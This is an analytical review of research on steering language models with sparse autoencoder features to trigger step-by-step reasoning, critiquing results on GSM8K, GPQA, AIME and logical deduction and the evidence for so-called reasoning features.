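None of the three AxBench ratings checks whether an answer is correct. The instruction rating comes closest, but Arad and colleagues, who use the same ratings, tell the judge to consider only whether the text is on the same topic as the request. For mathematical concepts, they took their instructions from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with numerical answers. A fluent solution with the wrong number could still get the top instruction rating.

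The concept rating can penalise a good answer. Jørgensen and Hansen asked a model how to say "good evening" in French while steering along a feature for alcohol. It correctly answered "Bonsoir", then warned against excessive drinking. The answer scored 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, for a total of 1.5. Without the irrelevant warning, its concept rating and total would both have been 0. An unsteered model scores close to zero on such requests however accurate it is, so the benchmark has no baseline for measuring whether steering makes answers more or less accurate.

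Steering can also interfere with a calculation. In another of their examples, a steered model had to calculate a 14% tip on $47.50, which is $6.65. It first divided "the silver medal" by 100, then multiplied medals by other medals, and ended with "$6-20 Silver medal". The judge rated this answer 0 for fluency, 0 for concept and 1 for instruction. The low score reflects the garbled text and the judge's failure to find the intended concept, not the wrong amount.

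The same limitation would apply if the concept were reasoning. Steering with a feature labelled "step-by-step calculation" could score highly on AxBench by making the model number its steps and write "therefore" between them, even if the result was wrong.

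## Triggering step-by-step reasoning with one feature

AxBench scores don't show whether steering can make a model better at a task. The strongest evidence that it can comes from He and colleagues. They amplified one feature at one token, which raised the accuracy of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K word problems from 24.5% to 73.3%. The low baseline explains much of that gain, because the baseline prompt asked only for the answer. When another prompt asked for the working, the model reached 79.3% without steering.

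### From two prompts to one feature

The search for features contrasts direct prompting with a CoT prompt, which asks the model to break the question into logical steps and lists three of them: analyse the given information, deduce intermediate conclusions and finalise the answer. He and colleagues ran both prompts on 1,000 questions from the training part of GSM8K. They measured every SAE feature of one layer at the first generation step, when the model has read the whole prompt and is about to choose the first token of its answer. If $\mu_k(p)$ is the average activation of feature $k$ under prompt $p$, the candidates are the features with the largest absolute value of

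$$\Delta_k = \mu_k(\text{CoT}) - \mu_k(\text{direct}).$$

Averaging over the whole answer or taking the maximum gave less effective features. He et al. suspect that the signal comes early and later tokens dilute it.

A feature with a large difference may still be an input feature that activates on the word "step" in the instructions and has no influence on the answer. The second stage therefore steers with each candidate individually, again on training questions, and keeps those that consistently have a positive effect. This screening serves the same purpose as Arad and colleagues' output score, but it doesn't require a list of tokens that the feature should promote.

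He and colleagues call the remaining features reasoning-related, a label that *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) disputes. They kept one feature for each of two Llama models, five for each of two Qwen3 models and ten for each of two Gemma 3 models, so only the Llama results show what a single feature can do. They report 26,624 features for the Qwen3-4B SAE, but three of the five features they steered have index numbers above 58,000, so their paper contains an error. They steer only at the first generation step, whereas some other experiments steer throughout a reasoning trace.

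### What the steered model does differently

The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K test questions, with the average length of the answer in tokens in brackets.

| Model | Direct | Steered direct | CoT | Steered CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) | 84.1% (227) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) | 96.5% (257) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) | 59.6% (393) |
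| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) | 62.5% (422) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) | 82.8% (232) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) | 92.8% (168) |

Direct scores are low because a model that answers at once has to solve the whole problem before it writes its first digit. Suppose a shop receives 12 boxes of 8 pencils and sends back 15 pencils. To give only the number of pencils left, the model must work out 96 internally and subtract 15 in the same pass through its layers. If it first writes "12 × 8 = 96", it only has to subtract, and both numbers are already in the text.

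Steering brings this written working back. In every model, the steered answers are several times as long as the direct ones, and the examples that He and colleagues print contain calculations. The Qwen3 models wrote out calculations even though their direct prompt explicitly forbade reasoning and ended with a control tag that switches off thinking mode. Steering closes 89% and 85% of the gap between direct prompting and CoT for the two Llama models, and between 71% and 102% across all six models.

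If the feature made written reasoning more accurate, rather than only starting it, it should also help a model that already reasons in writing. The last two columns show that in four of the six models, adding the feature to the CoT prompt changed accuracy by between −0.1 and +1.4 points. He and colleagues likewise conclude that the feature triggers a reasoning mode and does not refine reasoning already under way.

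The other two models provide the most interesting evidence on whether steering can beat a good prompt. With steering added to CoT, Llama-3.1-8B gained 4.8 points and Gemma-3-4B gained 4.7. The test set has 1,319 questions, so chance would typically move the difference between two such scores by about 1.5 points, and gains of nearly 5 are probably real. Their cause is less clear because the researchers tried neither a random feature nor a reworded prompt in the CoT condition. The steered model may, for example, have stated its final answer in the required form more reliably.

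Another apparent advantage of steering is that it shortens answers. Llama-3.3-70B needed 53 tokens when steered and 268 with the CoT prompt. He and colleagues suggest that the SAE may partly separate the computation from the tendency to spell it out. A simpler possible reason is that their CoT prompt lists three stages to work through, which encourages a long answer. A prompt that asked only for the calculations might produce answers as short as the steered ones and as accurate as the long ones, but they report no such comparison. The steered model also got 11.2% of the GSM8K problems wrong, against 3.9% with the CoT prompt, which is a larger gap than the phrase "comparable to or exceeding", which they use for this model, would suggest.

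### Logical deduction and science questions

Two other benchmarks test whether features found on arithmetic also help on other kinds of tasks. One is a logical-deduction task from BIG-Bench Hard in which the model works out the order of three objects from a few clues. The other is the Diamond subset of GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Answer lengths are given in brackets for GPQA because they matter there.

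| Model | Deduction: direct | Steered | CoT | GPQA: direct | Steered | CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.8% | 61.6% | 77.2% | 28.7% (2) | 28.2% (43) | 20.7% (423) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94.0% | 93.6% | 100.0% | 41.9% (2) | 44.9% (47) | 19.7% (495) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 39.6% | 66.4% | 82.8% | 26.7% (7) | 24.7% (237) | 15.6% (508) |
| Qwen3-4B | 83.2% | 88.4% | 98.8% | 32.8% (8) | 27.7% (418) | 18.8% (510) |
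| Gemma-3-4B | 59.6% | 65.6% | 50.0% | 30.8% (3) | 21.7% (353) | 26.2% (291) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 86.4% | 95.6% | 95.2% | 32.3% (2) | 33.3% (18) | 24.4% (404) |

On deduction, steering improved five of the six direct scores by 5 to 27 points, but in four of the six models it still fell well short of the CoT prompt. Unusually, Gemma-3-4B scored lower with the CoT prompt than with the direct prompt, and adding steering to the CoT prompt raised its score to 80.8%. The model may have failed to give a final answer in the expected form when it wrote out its reasoning, in which case steering may have fixed that problem rather than improved its deduction.

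On GPQA, steering lowered accuracy in four models and raised it slightly in two. He et al. attribute this to the questions, which they think rely less on multi-step reasoning, and point out that the CoT prompt did not help much either. But the CoT scores are suspiciously low, with five of the six models scoring below the 25% expected from guessing. Reasoning should not make a strong model do worse than guessing, yet Llama-3.3-70B falls from 41.9% to 19.7% with the CoT prompt.

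The answer lengths suggest that a token limit may be the explanation. The paper states no limit, but CoT answers on GPQA cluster just below 512 tokens, a common setting. Qwen3-4B's answers average 510 tokens with a standard deviation of only 12. If the limit was 512, at most about 5% of those answers can have stopped 50 or more tokens before it, so nearly all of them probably hit the limit before reaching a conclusion. An answer without a conclusion counts as wrong. The logical-deduction runs must have had a higher limit, because some of their averages exceed 512.

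The steered results on GPQA fit the same account. In the three models whose steered answers averaged fewer than 50 tokens, accuracy changed by −0.5, +1.0 and +3.0 points. In the three that wrote 237 to 418 tokens, it fell by 2.0, 5.1 and 9.1 points. The small changes could be due to chance on a test of about 200 questions, but the two models that wrote the most also lost the most accuracy.

An experiment in the appendix also points towards truncation. He and colleagues steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. Its CoT answers on GPQA averaged 3,573 tokens. With that much room, CoT raised accuracy from 34.3% to 42.9%, and steering raised it to 41.4%. The model's training may explain part of the difference from the other six models, but the result still suggests that written reasoning can help on GPQA. The flat results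 for the other six are therefore weak evidence about whether the feature helps on science questions.

Truncation may have affected GSM8K too. Qwen3-4B's CoT answers average 421 tokens with a standard deviation of 101, so many would reach a 512-token limit. Its score of 61.1% is also 17 points below that of Gemma-3-4B, a model of the same size. Steering and CoT may nearly tie in the Qwen models more because truncation lowered the CoT score than because steering worked well. The Llama comparison is more reliable because the CoT answers average 234 and 268 tokens, well below that limit.

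### Random features and a difference-in-means vector

As a control, He and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B with randomly chosen active features from the same layer. Over ten runs, accuracy averaged 26.1% and output length averaged 29 tokens, compared with 73.3% and 83 tokens for the selected feature. The choice of feature clearly matters. Features steered at the same nominal strength may not disturb the model equally, as with Li and colleagues' random directions, but this is unlikely to explain a 47-point gap in accuracy.

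They then compared the SAE features with a difference-in-means vector, which they built from activations at the last token of the CoT and direct prompts for GSM8K training questions. They added this vector at the first generation step, at a strength tuned on validation questions.

| Model and task | Direct | Difference in means | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 24.5% (17) | 68.4% (88) | 73.3% (83) |
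| Llama-3.1-8B, deduction | 50.8% (3) | 56.0% (3) | 61.6% (53) |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 34.5% (32) | 34.6% (32) | 60.0% (141) |
| Qwen3-4B, deduction | 83.2% (13) | 83.6% (13) | 88.4% (74) |
| Gemma-3-4B, GSM8K | 8.4% (6) | 16.2% (46) | 74.0% (243) |
| Gemma-3-4B, deduction | 59.6% (5) | 59.6% (5) | 65.6% (191) |

The SAE features do better in every row, which He and colleagues take as support for preferring SAEs. But the comparison favours the SAE in one respect, because its features had already passed a test of whether they work for steering, while the researchers built only one averaged vector per model. For Gemma, they also compared ten features with one vector.

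The lengths in brackets are more informative than the comparison between the methods, because success depended mostly on whether the model started to write out its working. In the one case where the averaged vector made answers about five times as long without breaking them, Llama on GSM8K, it did nearly as well as the SAE feature. It left answers as short as before in four cases, and in three of them accuracy stayed within half a point of the direct score. In the fourth, Llama on deduction, the averaged vector, not the SAE feature, raised accuracy by 5 points with no extra tokens. On a few hundred questions that could be chance, but a gain without longer answers is the kind of result that would suggest better reasoning inside the model.

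### Does the feature track reasoning or its wording?

Step-by-step answers are full of words such as "first", "next" and "therefore", so a feature that rises under a CoT prompt may respond only to that style. To test this, He et al. wrote a pseudo-CoT prompt that asks the model to restate the problem step by step using those connecting words, without doing any calculation, and then give the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, this prompt activated the feature less than direct prompting did. Prompts that replaced "step by step" with "think", "solve carefully" or "explain" all activated it strongly.

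This rules out the idea that the feature responds only to one prompt template or to a request for connecting words, but it doesn't show that the feature takes part in the calculation. A restatement and a solution usually open with different words, so a feature that prepares the model to begin a worked solution would behave the same way. Pseudo-CoT also tests only what activates the feature, not what amplifying it does.

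The feature's natural behaviour is another reason for caution, because it suggests that CoT prompting doesn't normally work by switching the feature on. On 200 GSM8K questions, He and colleagues recorded the feature's highest activation in the first 20 tokens of each answer, which averaged 0.10 under CoT prompting and 0.01 under direct prompting. The correlation between activation and prompt type is statistically significant but weak, at 0.14, and accounts for about 2% of the variance. Under CoT the standard deviation is 0.41, four times the mean, so a minority of answers with high activations must account for most of the mean. If CoT prompting worked mainly through this feature, one would expect it to be active in most CoT answers. Within each prompt type, activation had almost no correlation with whether the answer was correct.

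Amplifying the feature is therefore enough to start written reasoning, but ordinary CoT may often start without it. He and colleagues repeated the search on the other two benchmarks and compared the top 25 candidates from each. GSM8K shared about five features with GPQA and four with the deduction task, while GPQA and the deduction task shared about eleven. Features found on GPQA still raised scores on GSM8K and the deduction task. This suggests that many features can trigger the same behaviour and that no single one controls it.

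### Suppressing 25 features

Suppression tests whether written reasoning fails when the features are missing. He et al. took the top 25 candidate features in Qwen3-4B and subtracted their contribution from the residual stream at every token, both while the model read the CoT prompt and while it wrote. They set the suppression strength separately for each benchmark, using validation questions.

| Benchmark | Direct | CoT | CoT with 25 features suppressed |
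|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.5% (32) | 61.1% (421) | 12.1% (479) |
| Deduction | 83.2% (13) | 98.8% (458) | 62.8% (401) |
| GPQA | 32.8% (8) | 18.8% (510) | 21.7% (476) |

The answers stayed long while accuracy on the first two benchmarks collapsed. He et al. rightly conclude that writing a long answer is not enough to get it right. They also take the drop as causal evidence that these features contribute to reliable reasoning under CoT.

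The second conclusion needs more support. Suppression lowered scores to 22 points below direct prompting on GSM8K and 20 points below it on deduction. If it had only removed the benefit of written reasoning, scores should have fallen to about the level of direct prompting, so it also damaged something that direct answers need. Suppression was also a far larger intervention than the steering it is meant to complement, changing 25 features at every token rather than five features at one token. The experiment lacks a control that suppresses 25 other, equally active features. Without it, we cannot tell whether the suppressed features carry reasoning or are needed for coherent output of any kind.

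Research on a related model makes the second possibility credible. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), suppressing the most active SAE features in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B consistently disrupted mathematical typesetting and the box in which the model puts its final answer. In thinking mode, it also led to longer but less informative continuations. A grader that looks for the final answer in a set format would mark many such outputs wrong even if the reasoning was good. With the feature suppressed, Qwen3-4B's answers on GSM8K also ran long, averaging 479 tokens, close to the apparent limit, so a good part of the fall from 61.1% to 12.1% could come from unfinished answers. The drop on deduction is better evidence because the answers there became shorter.

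### How much a first word can do

Amplifying the Llama feature changes the first token the model is likely to produce. In a GSM8K example from He and colleagues, the unsteered model's most likely first tokens are a dollar sign and numbers such as 16 and 12. With steering, the most likely token is "Let", a common way to begin a worked solution. When they delayed the intervention beyond the first step, the benefit of the single feature dropped sharply and soon approached zero, presumably because the model had already begun to state a number. With ten features, the benefit faded more slowly.

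Researchers have known for years that an opening word can trigger step-by-step reasoning. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the phrase "Let's think step by step", which raised the accuracy of an early OpenAI model on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. Starting the answer with "First," gave 77.3%, while "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (2024) later showed that, with no change to the prompt, Google's PaLM 2 often wrote out its reasoning when it took one of its less likely first tokens and then continued as usual.

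It is therefore natural to compare a steering vector with the word it causes the model to write, as *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) does. The experiments used the base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which were not trained as assistants. Xie computed the difference-in-means vector by subtracting activations for a plain question from activations for the same question after eight worked examples. For the SAE, Xie chose a feature that was among the most active with the examples but not among the most active without them.

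Xie found that a constant push along an SAE feature made the smaller model repeat "Since" over and over. The strength therefore shrinks as the answer proceeds,

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha}{(1 + \omega t)^k},$$

where $t$ counts the tokens written so far. With the values for the larger model, $\alpha = 400$, $\omega = 0.5$ and $k = 3$, the strength is 400 at the first token, 50 at the third and about 3 at the ninth, so this too is mainly an intervention on the opening words.

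On Gemma-2-9B, the difference-in-means vector consistently made the model begin with "First". The SAE feature behaved much like the word "to". The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and three sets of mostly easier word problems.

| Method, Gemma-2-9B | GSM8K | ASDiv | MAWPS | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 22.37% | 73.13% | 80.82% | 64.70% |
| Written instruction | 44.43% | 74.62% | 82.33% | 61.20% |
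| The word "First" | 58.15% | 73.63% | 83.25% | 57.40% |
| Difference in means | 58.68% | 74.71% | 82.90% | 56.00% |
| The word "to" | 51.55% | 76.79% | 85.43% | 68.30% |
| One SAE feature | 52.16% | 76.93% | 85.47% | 70.80% |
| Eight worked examples | 69.68% | 82.71% | 95.30% | 80.60% |

The vector and the word "First" have similar effects on all four datasets. Both add about 36 points on GSM8K and little on ASDiv and MAWPS, and both lower SVAMP scores by 7 to 9 points. This similarity makes a deeper explanation for the vector's effect unlikely. The SAE feature's scores match those of the word "to" just as closely on three of the four datasets. On SVAMP the feature scores 2.5 points higher, but with a different decay rate from the one used for its GSM8K result, and the same figures appear in both the tuning comparison and the main results. The higher score may therefore reflect the choice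 of setting.

The difference in means beats the SAE feature by 6.5 points on GSM8K and loses by 14.8 on SVAMP, but results for the opening words "First" and "to" differ by nearly as much. Much of the apparent difference between the two methods of extracting features therefore comes from the opening words. Xie similarly found that neither method consistently outperformed simple prompting on reasoning.

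The scores count an answer as correct if the right number appears anywhere in the output. This lenient count favours longer answers, which contain more numbers. It adds less than a tenth of a point to the unsteered GSM8K score but more than 5 points to the difference in means. Under the stricter count, which takes the last number as the answer, "First" scores 53.90% and the vector 53.37%, so the two are still roughly tied. The gap to eight worked examples grows to 16 points. On Gemma-2-2B, the best steering result on GSM8K is 18.88%, against 27.30% with the examples. The examples cue a base model to start reasoning and also show it what a complete solution looks like and where it ends.

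Other results suggest an opening word can explain most, but not all, of a vector's benefit. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a vector to raise accuracy on mathematics, rather than looking for a feature. In the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the trained vector mainly made "To" more likely as the first token, and adding "To" to the prompt of the unsteered model recovered about 75% of the gain. A vector one layer earlier performed better and worked differently. It also favoured words such as "calculations" and the line breaks that precede a block of mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B showed a weaker version of the last-layer effect, with "Step" as the favoured word. The feature that He and colleagues amplify in that model is at layer 19, so later layers could turn it into more than a preference for one word.

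Changing the first word of a model's reasoning can make the rest much shorter. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, took reasoning that began with "Okay" or "Alright", replaced only that word with "First" or "To", and kept the next 199 tokens unchanged. In a distilled Qwen model with seven billion parameters, the rest of the reasoning shrank from an average of 1,019 tokens to 347 with "First" and 483 with "To", while accuracy on GSM8K fell by about a point or less. The model evidently continues to attend to the first token as it generates text. When Liu and colleagues blocked attention to that token at the positions most sensitive to the change, the difference in length between "First" and "Okay" shrank by 51% to 96%.

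Steering at the first generation step can thus work in two ways. It changes which word the model writes, and it leaves an altered activation at that position, which the layers above the intervention can use at every later token. An experiment could separate these effects by making the unsteered Llama-3.1-8B begin its answer with "Let" under the direct prompt. If accuracy rose to about 73%, the word would account for the whole effect. Any shortfall would be the feature's contribution beyond the word. He and colleagues do not report this test.

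## Supposed reasoning features tested on competition mathematics and science questions

A feature that researchers label "reasoning" may only detect words that can start step-by-step reasoning, such as "Let" or "First". Ma, Liang and colleagues tested this possibility in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, using the 100 most promising SAE features for each of 14 combinations of model, layer and set of reasoning texts. They found no feature that tracked reasoning independently of its wording. They also amplified three features while a Gemma model answered competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and none of its scores improved.

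### How a word detector passes for a reasoning feature

The search for candidates compares reasoning texts with ordinary ones. One set of reasoning texts, s1K-1.1, contains solutions to 1,000 hard mathematics problems written by Google's Gemini and by DeepSeek-R1. The other contains explained answers to questions on many subjects. The ordinary texts come from the Pile, a large collection of general English text. Ma and colleagues took 1,000 texts from each collection, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$,

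$$d_i = \frac{\bar a_i^{\,\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_i^{\,\text{ordinary}}}{s_i},$$

where the two averages are over texts and $s_i$ is the pooled standard deviation. A value of 1 means that the averages lie one standard deviation apart.

A feature can score well on this measure without representing anything about reasoning. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 whenever a text contains the word "need" and 0 otherwise, and that the word occurs in 60% of the reasoning texts and 20% of the ordinary ones. The average activations are 6 and 2, the pooled standard deviation is about 4.5, and $d$ is 0.89. The feature's AUROC is 0.70. The real candidates had similar scores. Their average $d$ was between 0.60 and 1.02 depending on the model, layer and texts, and when Ma and colleagues ranked the features of one Gemma model by AUROC instead, the top 100 had an average AUROC of 0.667.

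Two choices in the method make such mistakes more likely. The score uses the highest activation in the text, so a single occurrence of a word is enough to raise it. The method also uses only the first 64 tokens of a worked solution, which mostly restate the problem and outline a plan. A feature involved in the difficult steps that come later may not be active yet.

The same pattern appears in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), which also ranks features by differences in activation but starts from a reward signal. It interprets two strong features. One responds to mathematical terms such as "matrix" and "theta", and the other to words such as "think", "formula" and "must". The paper does not claim that either feature causes reasoning.

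The candidate features also depend heavily on the texts used to find them. In the Gemma 3 models, the top 100 features for the mathematics texts and the top 100 for the general questions shared only 11 to 32 features. A feature for reasoning in general should appear in both lists.

### Inserting a few words into ordinary text

To find out which candidates respond to words alone, Ma and colleagues inserted a few of the tokens on which each feature was most active into ordinary texts. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text or inserting a common three-token phrase. For each feature, they compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones and kept the largest of the eight effects.

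Between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded to the inserted words, depending on the configuration. These figures are from the 2026 ICML version; the January preprint reported 59% to 94%. A candidate counted as responding if the effect size $d$ was at least 0.2, which is a weak effect. If activations follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.2 means that a text with the inserted words activates the feature more than a text without them 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For a large effect, a $d$ of 0.8 or more, the figure is at least 71%. Between 23% and 66% of the candidates showed a large effect.

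The words therefore explain some candidates well and others only slightly. In the older Gemma 2 models, inserted words had a large effect on 1% to 8% of the candidates and almost none on about half. In Gemma-3-12B, in the configuration that Ma and colleagues later used for steering, the inserted words raised median activation from 26 on ordinary text to 69, less than halfway to the 144 measured on reasoning text. Mean activation rose from 417 to 550, close to the 558 measured on reasoning text, but a few very active features dominate the means.

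### Counterexamples written by a model

A feature that does not respond to single words may still respond to a style of writing. For the candidates that passed the insertion test, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro guess what each feature detects and then try to show that it does not detect reasoning. Gemini wrote texts without reasoning that were meant to activate the feature, and a text succeeded if it drove activation above half of the feature's maximum on the reasoning texts. Gemini also reworded solutions so that they would not activate the feature, and these succeeded if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds, with five new texts of each kind per round, and stopped after three successes of each kind.

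None of the 248 cases examined (up to 20 features per configuration) qualified as a reasoning feature. The same procedure found none among 117 cases from Llama-3.1-8B and the two Gemma 2 models.

For example, one feature of Gemma-3-4B was highly active on solutions that began "First, I need to", including one that subtracted a lost stamp from a collection of six. It was just as active on a passage that opened with the same words but was about wiping crumbs off a table. When Gemini rewrote the stamp problem without the phrase, but kept the subtraction and the correct answer, the feature was barely active.

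The reworded solutions are stronger evidence than the texts meant to contain no reasoning. Several of those texts describe someone working out what to do. In one, the writer is assembling a bookshelf and looks for pre-drilled holes to work out which board goes at the bottom. This is arguably practical reasoning, and a feature for planning ought to respond to it. But it is hard to explain why a feature for mathematical reasoning would not respond to a correct subtraction just because the reworded solution leaves out "I need to".

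The standard is also very strict. The model searches for errors, and three of each kind are enough to reject a feature, even if it activates correctly on nearly every other text. Running the same search on features with an undisputed meaning, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, would show how many of them survive. Ma and colleagues note that their tests look for single features that stand for reasoning. If a model spreads its reasoning over many features, each could fail the tests while the group still carried the computation.

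### Why a sparsity penalty keeps the cue and loses the rest

Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem that suggests why SAEs might produce word detectors. They describe an activation on a reasoning text as the sum of a fixed cue, such as the mark left by the word "wait", and a part that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g.$$

Here $v_1$ is the cue's direction and $a$ its strength. The vector $g$ is random and spreads evenly over $n$ other directions, all at right angles. Its squared length is 1 on average, so $b$ sets the scale of the varying part. They then assume an ideal SAE that already has one feature for every direction and is penalized by $\lambda$ for each unit of activity.

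The best this SAE can do is to move every coordinate towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and set any coordinate smaller than that to zero. The cue pays this price once and keeps $a - \lambda/2$. The varying part pays it in each of its $n$ directions, where its typical size is only $b/\sqrt{n}$. As $n$ grows, the pieces become smaller and more of them fall below the cut-off. If $z_2, \dots, z_{n+1}$ are the feature activations for the varying part, the theorem limits their expected energy, meaning the sum of their squares:

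$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=2}^{n+1} z_i^2\right] \le b^2\,\frac{2\varphi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b},$$

where $\varphi(u) = e^{-u^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$ is the height of the standard bell curve. The proof also contains an exact formula, which gives smaller values than the bound. With a penalty-to-scale ratio $\lambda/b$ of 0.5, the numbers are as follows.

| Varying dimensions | Typical size in each | Cut-off | *u* | Bound, as a share of *b*² | Exact share |
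|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25*b* | 0.25*b* | 1 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.10*b* | 0.25*b* | 2.5 | 0.014 | 0.0024 |

A cue of strength $b$ keeps three quarters of its strength, or 56% of its energy, in both rows. The SAE loses almost all of the 100-dimensional part, even though its dictionary contains every direction needed to represent that part.

The result depends on the assumption that reasoning varies evenly over many dimensions. If the varying part occupied a single dimension, 66% of its energy would survive under the exact formula, a larger share than for the cue. The theorem therefore shows how an SAE could miss reasoning, but not that reasoning in language models varies this way.

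It also covers only SAEs with this kind of penalty. For SAEs that keep only the $K$ most active features, a companion theorem limits the surviving share to $K(2\ln(2n)+2)/n$. With one active feature and 100 dimensions, the limit is 13%. But the SAEs that He and colleagues trained for the Qwen models keep 192 features, and activations in Qwen3-4B have 2,560 dimensions. For any $n$ up to 2,560, the limit exceeds 100% and so places no restriction on the surviving share.

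### Steering on AIME and GPQA

For the steering test, Ma and colleagues took the three features of layer 22 in Gemma-3-12B that best separated the mathematics texts from ordinary text. They added each feature's decoder direction at twice its highest activation on the reasoning texts, apparently at every token. The prompt contained one worked example with its reasoning, and the model could write up to 16,384 tokens, so it already reasoned at length without steering. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond and AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American competition for strong high-school students, each with a whole-number answer.

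| | AIME 2024 | Problems solved | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 8 of 30 | 37.9% |
| Feature 1053 | 20.0% | 6 of 30 | 13.6% |
| Feature 0 | 10.0% | 3 of 30 | 20.2% |
| Feature 578 | 26.7% | 8 of 30 | 33.3% |

AIME has only 30 problems and the model samples its answers, so even the largest drop, from eight problems solved to three, could be chance. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and the losses there for features 1053 and 0 are far too large to be chance, while the loss for feature 578 is not. Ma and colleagues summarise the results as minimal changes or slight degradations, which understates a fall from 37.9% to 13.6%.

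The 20.2% for feature 0 is compatible with guessing, which gives about 25%, but 13.6% is clearly below it. As with the low CoT scores that He and colleagues reported on GPQA, a score this far below chance suggests that many outputs never reached a readable answer, for instance because the model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. If the remaining answers were pure guesses, about 45% of the outputs would have to be unreadable to produce this score. If the remaining answers were as accurate as the unsteered model's, the unreadable share would be about 64%. Ma and colleagues do not report how many answers they could not parse, so readers cannot tell from the scores how much of the drop came from worse reasoning and how much from unreadable output.

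Ma and colleagues tried only one steering strength for all three features, so the test is weak evidence about what the features could do at a better setting. They describe the experiment as supplementary and do not base their main conclusion on it. They also point out that a gain would not have shown that a feature represents reasoning. They cite earlier work that raised scores on AIME problems by inserting the word "wait" whenever the model was about to stop thinking.

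### Gains on the same benchmarks

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, used the same steering formula at the same strength and found higher scores on both benchmarks. They steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which reasons at length by default. They looked for features that are active near ten words typical of R1's reasoning, which express uncertainty, reflection or a change of approach. They picked 46 of the top 200 features by hand and steered with each one on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Nine features raised accuracy by at least half a point. They tested these nine further, along with one that shortened the reasoning.

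Without steering, the model scored 53.3% on AIME 2024 and 50.0% on GPQA Diamond, based on the majority answer from four attempts. The paper reports results for seven of the ten features. Steering with these gave scores from 56.7% to 66.7% on AIME and from 46.5% to 54.0% on GPQA. Six of the seven improved scores on AIME, GPQA and MATH-500. Most also lengthened the reasoning, by up to 20.5% on MATH-500.

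These gains are less certain than their consistency suggests. On AIME, steering adds only one to four solved problems, and every feature is compared with the same unsteered score of 16 out of 30. If the unsteered model had solved 18, only one of the seven features would still be ahead. The GPQA gains are two to eight questions out of 198. The MATH-500 scores don't independently confirm the gains, because the features were chosen using that benchmark. The results are encouraging, but repeating the test with several unsteered runs could remove much of the difference.

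The three Gemma features are a poor sample. Galichin and colleagues narrowed 65,536 features to 46 that looked relevant, but only nine of these helped noticeably on MATH-500, and eight lowered accuracy by up to 4 points. Three features picked at random from the 46 would include none of the nine about half the time. Ma and colleagues steered with their three highest-ranked features without first checking whether any had a useful effect.

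### Different experiments and a real disagreement

He et al. raised arithmetic scores by 25 to 66 points by using a feature to trigger reasoning at the first token. Their experiment differs from those that found losses on AIME and GPQA in nearly every respect that should affect the outcome, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

| | He and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | Galichin and colleagues |
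|---|---|---|---|
| Model before steering | Mostly answers at once | Reasons after a worked example | Reasons by default |
| Steered tokens | First generated token | Apparently all | All generated tokens |
| Choice of features | Activation difference, then a steering test | Activation difference only | Activity near ten words, review by hand, then a steering test |
| Strength | Tuned for each model | Fixed | Tuned on MATH-500 |
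| Tasks | School arithmetic, deduction, GPQA | AIME, GPQA | MATH-500, AIME, GPQA |

Whether the model already reasons at baseline probably matters most, because a feature that only starts written reasoning would then have little to add. The most similar experiments in the first two studies support this. Both steered Gemma-3-12B on GPQA Diamond with a prompt that asked for reasoning, and neither found a gain. In He and colleagues' experiment, the score fell from 24.4% to 22.2%, a difference well within chance. The larger losses in the other study may come from steering at every token, at a strength that nobody had tuned for this model. The two groups steered different features in this model, since one worked at layer 31 and the other at layer 22.

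The groups disagree about what such features represent. He and colleagues conclude that theirs is "linked to reasoning computation, not surface formatting", mainly because a prompt that asked for connecting words without any calculation failed to activate it. That prompt was a single attempt, written by hand, to activate the feature with text that contains no reasoning. In the counterexample test, Gemini could write new texts after each unsuccessful attempt, and three quarters of the features it examined failed the test within two rounds. He and colleagues' feature has not been through such a search, nor through one for reworded solutions that leave it inactive. The result from one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the feature would pass the test.

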